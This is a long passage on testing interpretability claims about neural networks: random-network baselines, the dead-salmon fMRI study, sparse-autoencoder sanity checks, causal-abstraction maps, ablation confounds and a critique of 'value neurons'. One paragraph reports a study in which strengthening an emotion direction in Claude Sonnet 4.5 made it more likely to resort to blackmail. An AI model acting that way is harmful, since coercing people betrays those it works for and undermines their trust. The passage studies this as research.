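Wang and colleagues suggest that the division between expression and suppression may be fundamental to how neural networks compute, and say this is not entirely surprising given the role of inhibition in biological brains. The arithmetic alone explains why both signs appear, but not why the 16 heads agree. They could have disagreed, so their agreement is the claim worth testing. There is at least one more mundane explanation for it, which is that some tokens may be more sensitive than others to any change in the model.

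The opposite mistake is to make a strong claim true by widening a definition, as when a "common mycorrhizal network" no longer requires continuous fungal threads. The word "structure" carries a similar risk in the embryology paper. Wang and colleagues define it as a coherent pattern in how a model's components respond to particular inputs, so the fin counts as a structure as soon as the susceptibilities show that pattern. Many readers will take "computational structure" to mean a mechanism, and showing a mechanism requires much more evidence.

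The team contrasts its definition with the idea of a circuit and recommends studying the fin's mechanism next. Yet its abstract describes the fin as "dedicated to counting space tokens", which is a claim about what a mechanism does. Using "response pattern" for the wide sense and "mechanism" only for the narrow one would prevent this confusion.

Bartha notes that the models and images guiding a research programme evolve as its concepts change, but that a single argument from analogy needs words with stable meanings. Researchers can therefore change what they mean by "organ" or "development" from one study to the next, as long as each word keeps the same meaning in a study's evidence and its conclusion.

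A fixed meaning also allows an analogy to fail. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought atoms produce light much as tuning forks produce sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they searched the light's spectrum for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body, until quantum theory supplied a different explanation. If they had let "vibration" mean any regular pattern, no spectrum could have counted against the analogy.

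## Comparing a finding with randomised networks

After restating a finding as a plain claim, a researcher can run the same method on a system for which the claim is certainly false. If the result is much the same, the original result is weak evidence for the claim. The best-known test of this kind, from neuroscience, used a dead fish.

### The salmon in the scanner

Functional MRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measures changes in blood oxygen in each one. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge what the people were feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they tested, sixteen differed significantly between the photograph and rest periods at P < 0.001, and several of these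 formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

The problem was the number of tests. At that threshold, 8,064 tests of pure noise give about eight false positives on average. Sixteen could still arise by chance, because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to cluster and their number varies a lot.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale. Suppose a researcher runs 120 tests at the usual 5% threshold and none of the effects tested for is real. The expected number of false positives is 120 × 0.05 = 6. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0004.

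Bennett's team used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. With either correction, no voxel in the salmon was significant, even when the team raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

Many researchers were not making such corrections. In their full 2010 paper, Bennett and colleagues reviewed the brain-imaging studies that five journals had published in 2008. Between 25% and 40% of the studies, depending on the journal, had not corrected for multiple tests. A Scientific American blog post, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, reports that this share had fallen to about 10% by the time the salmon study won its Ig Nobel Prize.

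The notice for a 2013 talk in Vanderbilt University's *Department of Biostatistics Seminar/Workshop Series* includes the objection that a finding of similar size in a dead minnow would have survived the correction. A smaller fish has fewer voxels, so the corrected threshold would be less strict. The objection is fair, because corrections limit how often chance produces a positive result but can't show whether a particular result is real.

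For interpretability, the choice of subject matters more than the statistical correction. Bennett's team knew in advance that the dead salmon could not be thinking about people's emotions. Interpretability researchers can be similarly certain about a network with random weights, because it has learned nothing.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that has since been revised, applies the idea to BERT, an older language model. The team gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main components of variation in each layer correlated with the sentences' sentiment. Some did, at P < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

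The team left out the correction for multiple tests to imitate the salmon study, and did not expect the correlations to survive such a correction. They regard this as the easy case. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network, so correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove it.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

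- Estimation error means that the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or that the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. A researcher might, for example, look for a single direction when the network represents the concept in a more complicated way.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
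- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for instance, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment and reports that the network computes it.

The BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Comparison with random networks helps most with mismatches, because it separates what training produced from what was available without training.

### Scoring the trained network against random ones

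To make the comparison, the researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. They then create N networks of the same design with random weights and repeat the whole procedure on each, including training a new probe. The P value is

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same pool as the N randomised networks. It would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1 networks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(N + 1). The formula therefore adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator.

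Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sentiment probe is 85% accurate on a trained network, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on 100 random networks average 78%, and two of them reach 85% or more, so p = 3/101, or about 0.03. The trained network's score is 35 points above guessing but only 7 above the random networks' average. The 7-point difference is the evidence that training made sentiment easier to read.

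With 20 random networks, the smallest possible P value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for a single test at the 5% level. A researcher who tests twelve layers separately needs at least 239 random networks, because the Bonferroni threshold drops to about 0.0042. The researcher can use fewer by scoring every network, trained or random, on the accuracy of its best layer and running one test.

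*The Dead Salmons* reports three probing experiments, each using 100 random networks. For sentiment, the team trained probes on 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

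BERT may represent sentiment despite this result. A random network also receives the words "incredible" and "horrible", and a probe can learn a lot from them. With only 1,000 sentences, the experiment may also have missed a moderate advantage for the trained network. That advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

The third experiment tested how well a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of named places from activations in a small Pythia model. This time the team kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first assigns to each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, though the paper describes the improvement as slight.

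The team concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. To show this, the team would have to compare the trained layers with the embeddings themselves, not with the random layers' 38%. Layers that passed the embeddings through unchanged would add no geographical information, yet they would score 45% and also beat the random layers.

### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

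Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check well known in interpretability in 2018. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their two tests. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively. In the other, they trained the network on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. One well-known method, guided backpropagation, failed the test with random weights. Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and still be uninformative.

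Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights randomised, but with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
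- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model's original starting weights, before any training;
- a noise control, in which each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so that "cat" had nothing in common with the next "cat".

For 100 features from each SAE, a larger language model wrote an explanation based on the passages that activated the feature most. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a set of passages activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

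In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

In the randomised models, most features responded to one token or a few. For example, one responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate explanations. The explanation score did not reflect this difference because a feature that detects a single word is easy to explain.

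Some of the machine-written explanations were also broader than their evidence. The explanation for one feature in a randomised model covered "Adjectives describing size" and nouns for things described by size, but "small" is the only active token in all three top examples printed in the paper.

Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title makes a narrower claim, about the scores rather than the SAEs, and fits the experiments better. They say SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. Even the new title is a little stronger than the abstract, where they say the scores are similar "in many settings".

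In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on ordinary language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, but restricted what the SAEs could learn. In one version, each feature's direction was a fixed random vector. In another, the SAE could learn the directions but not which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move only within a fixed distance of their random starting points.

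The third version came close to ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.79 against their 0.85 for reconstructing activations and 0.88 against 0.90 for explanations. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language, it scored 0.78 against 0.72–0.74. The team concludes that random baselines match fully trained SAEs.

That conclusion is too strong, because the third version isn't really random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. This is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The SAEs with completely fixed directions did much worse on reconstruction (0.58) and editing (0.57–0.62). They matched ordinary SAEs, with both scoring 0.70, at recognising a concept, such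 as a text's topic, from a single feature. Among tens of thousands of random directions, one will often happen to correlate with the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though how weak depends on the type of SAE and the data.

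A check like this can narrow a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on example answers leaves a detectable trace in its activations. Using a trained SAE, the researchers measured the trace at 15.9 standard deviations from what they would expect by chance. When they replaced the SAE's features with random directions, they measured it at 16.4. The trace is evidently real, but detecting it doesn't depend on the features the SAE learned, so the researchers decided not to call it an "SAE signature". They tried only one set of random directions, and say that others might behave differently.

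Other findings survive the comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 concepts in the individual dimensions of three language models. The search found none of them in randomised versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 in a randomised Mistral. The paper attributes those 11 to similarities between the input embeddings that persist through the random layers. There was only one random network for each model, so the formula could not give a P value below 0.5 for any of them. Still, the trained Qwen scored much higher than the random one, at 0.80 compared with 0.61.

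### Circuits and causal abstraction

Interventions can give impressive results even on random networks, although they might seem safer than probes and SAEs because they test what a network does and not only what a researcher can read from it.

In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for a part of the network's activity that corresponds to it. Since the variable may be spread over many neurons, the researcher first uses an alignment map to rewrite the activations in new coordinates. To test the match, they copy that part of the rewritten activations from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The percentage of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

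*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the result depends on the map. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and leaves the model to name the recipient. The proposed variable records the order of the names. A flexible, non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler problem, deciding whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal, accuracy on random networks was over 80%.

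The flexible map is itself a trained network, with up to eight layers in the Pythia experiments, so it can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. The map's accuracy was low on names that were not in its training data. If it had captured a general mechanism in the model, it should have been accurate on new names too.

Linear maps did better on this check. One Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

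Sutter's team also proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network under certain assumptions, including that the network already performs the task. Most existing studies use linear maps instead. *The Dead Salmons* therefore overstates the theorem when it describes it as a proof that existing causal-abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks in general. The evidence about random networks comes from the experiments, although Sutter's team also mentions earlier studies in which causal-abstraction methods sometimes scored above chance on random models.

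Linear maps can mislead in trained networks too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Using a linear map, they found what looked like a variable for carrying the one, and changing it altered the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. The map had apparently combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changes the answer. Comparing the model with a random network would probably not reveal this problem, because a random network can't add and is unlikely to have a direction that reliably changes an answer by ten.

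A researcher can also compare a circuit with other parts of the same trained network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This rules out the possibility that any equally large piece of the network would do as well, but it is a weak test and doesn't show that a circuit is the best explanation available.

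The score can also be a poor guide. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full network's output when they ablate everything else. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits found by the same method sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, even when the circuits were the same size. A high score with a low P value would not correct this, because the score does not measure what the researcher wants to know.

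### When a random network's score is not an error

A positive result on a random network need not be false. Random weights scramble the input, but much of its structure can survive. Heap and colleagues explain why with a simplified example. Suppose that an input x is a combination of a few features out of many, so that x ≈ Dz, with directions D and strengths z as in an SAE. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

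Wx ≈ (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same and most are still zero. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find the same features as one trained on the input. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but in small simulations the structure remained after these steps, and random networks sometimes made it sparser. The team did not determine how much each effect contributes to the results in Pythia.

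The noise control fits this explanation. Once a token no longer had a consistent embedding, there was no stable structure to preserve, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The feature for "papers" in a randomised model responds to the word "papers", so its explanation is correct, but it would be wrong to say that the model had learned the feature. Similarly, carbon in a seedling is real even if it arrived through soil water instead of a fungal network. The random network's score therefore counts against the claim that training put the information in the activations, but not against the claim that the activations contain it.

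The comparison can also make a trained network look less interesting than it is. A trained network may rely heavily on information that was already present in its input. A probe could then score the same on the trained and random networks, although only the trained one uses that information. Ablation is a better test of whether a network uses the information.

### Choosing what to randomise

Full randomisation is only one possible null case, and each alternative tests something different.

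| Null case | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The design and the input text | Whether the finding needs any training |
| Randomise everything except the embeddings | Also the trained embeddings | Whether trained layers do better than random ones |
| Reset one layer | All the other trained layers | Whether the finding depends on what that layer learned |
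| Shuffle the probe's labels | The trained network and its activations | Whether the probe could score as well by chance |
| Use an early checkpoint | The design and the first part of training | Whether the finding appears when the model learns the task |
| Randomise the SAE's directions | The trained network | Whether the result depends on the features the SAE learned |

Shuffled labels are the easiest null to beat. The randomised BERT would probably beat it, because its activations carry information about the words in each review and those words predict the true labels. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The test also differs from Adebayo's second test, which trained the whole network on shuffled labels.

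Resetting one layer also gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, so a lower score could mean that the layer did something specific or only that the reset disrupted the layers after it. An early checkpoint avoids this problem, but it has already learned some things, such as which words are common, so it isn't equivalent to an untrained network.

"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights randomised to the same scale as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than models with the original starting weights did. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the starting weights might therefore have credited training with a difference that came partly from the scale of the weights.

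*The Dead Salmons* argues that these comparisons need not take much computation. This is right for probes but less convincing for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov's team took about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of theirs. At that rate, training SAEs for the 20 random networks required for a P value below 0.05 would take ten days for one layer of a small model. In practice, researchers may manage only a few random networks and a clear difference in scores.

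The paper exempts exploratory work, in which researchers look for hypotheses but don't yet test them. That is reasonable as long as nobody later cites a hypothesis as a finding.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

A finding can beat every random network and still be only one of several explanations that fit the evidence. A question is identifiable if the available evidence picks out a single answer. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example of a question that is not identifiable. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

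Suppose that a researcher looks for the circuit responsible by setting everything outside a proposed circuit to 0. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small, and it even excludes the full answer, which is that the network uses both. Further interventions can separate the three candidates:

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | Researcher sets A to 1 | Researcher sets B to 1 |
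|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Correct | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 |
| B alone | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1. The circuit with B alone leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0.

Real networks often contain this kind of redundancy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied whether a network's behaviour determines a unique explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons*, its exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

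*The Dead Salmons* goes further and calls non-identifiability the common root of the failures it describes, but its own examples don't fully support this. The paper attributes the correlations in the randomised BERT to uncorrected tests and a mismatched claim. The SAE results also look more like a mismatch, since the explanation scores were accurate but didn't measure what training had added.

Non-identifiability is still the hardest of the four problems to fix, because more data and better P values don't remove it. The interventions that will separate the candidates are obvious in the example, but in a large network a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it. Until somebody finds that intervention, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

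## Ruling out other explanations of an intervention result

If ablating part of a network breaks a behaviour, the part mattered to that behaviour under those conditions. The result doesn't show what the part does, because removing it can break the behaviour for several reasons.

### Removing transistors from a processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors that engineers already understand. They studied three video games as the chip's behaviours, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

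Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any of roughly 1,560 transistors made no difference, and removing any of about as many others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. Jonas and Kording argue against calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might, even if removing it stops only that game. The transistors carry out elementary steps, such as part of an addition, and one game may happen to need a step that the others don't.

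The activity of some transistors in the processor closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of them has the job of representing brightness. Experiments on selectivity in neural networks have shown that a selective unit may be unimportant. In the processor, a part can have a completely general function even when removing it disrupts only some behaviors.

A processor is an extreme case because engineers designed it with little redundancy, and a single transistor may be too small to have a meaningful function of its own. Disabling a whole adder might have been more informative. The study therefore shows that inferring function from damage can fail, but not how often it fails in neural networks.

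### Damage that spreads and damage that heals

Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2015 study of zebra finches by Otchy and colleagues. The bird's singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song gets worse for a while and then recovers.

If the region were indispensable, destroying it should be at least as harmful as silencing it. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate damage doesn't measure the region's own contribution. The recovery could be due to those circuits settling down or to other parts of the brain taking over the region's function. In both cases, the bird can sing without the region, which the silencing experiment alone would not show.

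Ablating part of a language model resembles suddenly silencing part of a brain. It immediately disrupts the later layers, and the model cannot recover unless someone retrains it.

Models can also compensate immediately, which researchers call self-repair. After an attention head is gone, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from one input to the next. *RACE* (2026), which proposes a way of ranking neurons, mentions this compensation as a known confound. In the simplest case,

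measured effect = direct effect − compensation

Suppose that a head adds 2 logits to the score of the correct answer, and that later components add 1.5 logits more than usual when the head is removed. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 0.5 logits, so the head appears to be a quarter as important as it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this compensation to a step before the output, where the model divides its list of activations by the list's overall size. Removing one contribution can reduce that size, and the division then leaves the remaining contributions larger.

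An ablation can exaggerate a part's importance by disrupting everything downstream, or hide it if other parts of the model compensate for the loss (self-repair). The forest experiments had a similar problem because the mesh that cut a seedling off from a fungal network also changed where the seedling's own fungi could forage.

### From information to organisation

Hu and colleagues separate several claims that researchers often run together:

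| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe can read it | Whether the model uses it |
| The model uses the information | Changing that information alters later activity or behaviour as predicted | Which operation uses it |
| The component is causally relevant | Changing the component changes the behaviour | What the component does |
| The component has a particular causal role | Interventions give results that one proposed operation predicts and its rivals don't | How it depends on other components |
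| The components have a particular organisation | Interventions on several components and on the paths between them | Whether other models share the organisation |

Ablation can show that a component is causally relevant without showing which of its information the model uses. A single component can carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them. For example, a probe might read a problem's difficulty from a component that the model uses only to keep track of numerals. Ablating that component would impair the model's performance even if the model never used the information about difficulty.

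For organisation, Hu and colleagues use a mouse study by Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to move, neural activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts which movement it will make. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity there soon returned to its course. When they silenced both sides, it did not return before the waiting period ended. Either side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the researchers could not have established by silencing one side alone.

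Evidence for emotion in language models often shows only that a state is causally relevant to behaviour. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic's researchers extracted a direction for each of 171 emotion concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to resort to blackmail, so the direction is causally relevant. But the model uses the same directions for the emotions of users and of characters in stories, so the "desperate" direction might represent the concept of desperation wherever it is relevant, rather than a state of the model itself. Williams concludes that this study and two similar ones found states that affect behaviour but did not determine their functional role.

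### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Using probes and ablation, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that language models contain "value neurons", which predict whether an answer will succeed, and "dopamine neurons", which respond when success becomes more or less likely. Both names come from neuroscience.

The word "value" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Here the reward r is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The value of an unfinished answer s is the average reward that the model would get by continuing from that point:

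V(s) = E[r | s]

Suppose that a model has written two paragraphs of a solution. If researchers let it finish the solution ten times and four of the endings are correct, the estimated value is 0.4. If nine out of ten are correct after the next paragraph, the value has risen to 0.9. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change:

δ = γV(new state) − V(previous state)

The factor γ discounts later rewards, but it is so close to 1 here that it has almost no effect. In the example, δ is about +0.5, which means the new paragraph helped. A mistake would make δ negative.

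In this work, "neuron" means one coordinate of the hidden state, the running list of activations that passes between layers, rather than the usual unit inside a block. The standard argument for studying single neurons therefore doesn't apply.

To find value neurons, the team trains a small network as a probe on the hidden state in one layer. TD learning adjusts the probe's estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next, and the last estimate towards the actual reward. The team then scores each coordinate j by the total size of the weights that connect it to the probe's first layer:

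score(j) = Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

The value neurons are the coordinates that remain after the lowest-scoring ones are discarded. With less than 1% of the coordinates, the probe predicts success about as well as with all of them. This shows that a small set is enough, but not that the rest lack the information, since many coordinates could carry copies of it.

The procedure for dopamine neurons is similar. The team divides each answer into paragraphs, estimates the value after each one by generating several endings, and trains a probe to predict the TD error from the paragraph's average activations. It trains only on paragraphs that change the value by more than 0.3.

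### What the ablations found

The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons (about 36 coordinates) to zero in one layer at a time, then measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random coordinates removed | Next-token coordinates removed | Wanda's choice removed |
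|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

To get the next-token coordinates, the team trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a method for finding the least important parts of a model, but here the team ran it in reverse to choose the most important ones. A fifth set, chosen only by the size of the model's weights, left an average accuracy of 71.6%.

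With 500 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the small changes after removing random coordinates mean little. A fall of 38 to 74 points is far too large to be chance. The comparison with random coordinates also rules out that removing any 1% would do the same damage, and the next-token comparison shows that not every probe picks out coordinates whose removal lowers the score. Together, these results are strong evidence that the coordinates are causally relevant to mathematics in these layers of this model.

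Removing the coordinates that best predict the next token did no harm on average, which is also rather odd, since the model produces its answers by predicting tokens. Either the rest of the model carries the same information, or the probe's weights are a poor guide to which coordinates the model uses. If they are a poor guide for next-token prediction, they may be a poor guide for value too.

The team also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. After they removed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science questions in ARC. Accuracy changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions.

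The recall results at layer 2 rule out total collapse there, because a model that had stopped producing sensible text could not answer factual questions as well as before. But removing value neurons harmed mathematical performance least at layer 2. The team did not report the same test for layer 5, where accuracy on MATH500 fell almost to zero, so the recall results don't show that the damage at layer 5 was specific.

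### Other explanations for the damage

A few coordinates in a language model often have values far larger than the rest. Each block of a layer rescales all the coordinates by their overall size before using them, so removing a very large value changes the scale of the others. Xu and colleagues name the overlap between value neurons and these large coordinates as a possible confound. In layer 2, they also removed four sets of coordinates associated with unusually large activations or weights. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 65.8% and 76.0%, compared with 37.0% when they removed value neurons.

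That is good evidence against this explanation for layer 2, but not for the later layers. Sun and colleagues (2024), who described these "massive activations", found that they tend to appear abruptly after an early layer and that setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance. Removing them in layer 2 of the Qwen model did no harm, perhaps because they had not yet formed there.

An ablation could also hurt reasoning more than recall because reasoning answers are longer. A solution to a mathematics problem may take hundreds or thousands of tokens, while a factual answer takes a few. Suppose that an ablation adds a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the answer. A 1,000-token answer would avoid such an error about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), while a five-token answer would avoid it 99.5% of the time. Slight general damage would then look like damage specific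 to reasoning.

The ablated coordinates might instead carry information about the question. Layers 2 to 5 come early in a 28-layer model, where the list still contains much of the input. If the value neurons help to represent numerals or mathematical notation, removing them would harm the model's answers to mathematics problems but not to a question about a country's capital. A probe for success could select such coordinates because problems with more complicated notation tend to be harder.

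Some evidence suggests that the probe relies partly on simple properties of the question. In a test with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the team used a probe trained on MATH500 to predict which GSM8K problems the model would get right. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a problem the model gets right ranks above one it gets wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.692, the length of the question alone scored 0.661, and the model's own stated confidence scored 0.640. The probe may well have learned more than length, since it had to transfer to a new set of problems, but a good part of the prediction could come from cues like length.

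The probe does better at the last token of completed solutions, where its AUC was mostly above 0.8 in four models on another set of mathematics problems. By then, however, it could be detecting signs of failure in the text, such as rambling, rather than an estimate that the model makes for its own use.

Even if the coordinates do represent value, it is not obvious why removing them should stop the model from doing mathematics. An estimate of success isn't itself a step in the solution. The paper's motivating equation makes this clearer. For an idealised system that chooses its next token a optimally,

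log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π is the probability of choosing the token, Q is the value of continuing with that token, and τ controls how random the choice is. V is the same for every possible token, so it cancels when two tokens are compared:

π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ)

Such a system could lose V without changing its preferences. A real language model may differ. It might, for example, use an estimate of success to decide when to check its work. In that case, removing value neurons should affect checking and confidence first. A collapse to 1.2% is larger and less specific than the value hypothesis predicts, and general damage would explain it at least as well.

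### Controls that would separate the explanations

Comparison with a randomised network can't settle any of this, because a random network solves no mathematics problems for an ablation to disrupt. The controls have to use the trained model:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates have very large activations | In every layer, remove other coordinates with equally large activations | They do as much damage |
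| Slight damage accumulates over long answers | Have the ablated model copy out a long passage | Its errors increase steadily with length |
| The coordinates carry numerals and notation | Ask the ablated model to repeat the numbers in the question | It gets them wrong |
| The probe reads difficulty, not value | Compare several unfinished answers to the same problem | The probe cannot tell which will succeed |
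| Setting activations to zero disrupts later layers | Use the coordinates' average values instead, or briefly retrain the ablated model on ordinary text | Most of the lost accuracy returns |
| The choice of coordinates depends on the sample | Train new probes on new answers and remove only the coordinates they don't share | The unshared coordinates do as much damage |

Retraining is the closest equivalent to waiting for the finch to recover. The retraining text should contain no mathematics, so that the model can adjust to the missing coordinates without relearning the task.

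The last control matters because Xu and colleagues also name the stability of the selected neurons as an open question. Encouragingly, the top 1% of value neurons in the original Qwen model and in two versions trained by reinforcement learning had an overlap score of about 0.28–0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. The sets shared about 44% of their members, where chance would give 1%. But more than half of the selected neurons still differed, and the comparison was between related models, so it didn't test whether repeated probes on one model would select the same neurons.

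*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar control that removes neurons at every token position except the first. Many attention heads direct spare attention to the first token (an "attention sink"), and very large activations often occur there. If removing value neurons did much less damage when the first position was left intact, disruption of the attention sink would be a likely cause of the damage.

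Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, compared two ablations that did equal general harm, measured by how badly the model then predicted text. The main ablation, which targeted a small group of neurons, did more damage to grammar, while the control did more damage on tests of other abilities. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Slight general damage can't easily explain it, because whichever ablation did more general harm should be worse on both kinds of test. Xu and colleagues could apply the same method by removing enough other coordinates to match the general harm, then comparing the effects on mathematics and recall.

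Matched controls sometimes remove an apparent effect. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models together. In 100 paired tests, removing the features specific to one version had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of removing random features of the same magnitude, even though the version-specific features recurred with different random seeds, which might suggest that they were important.

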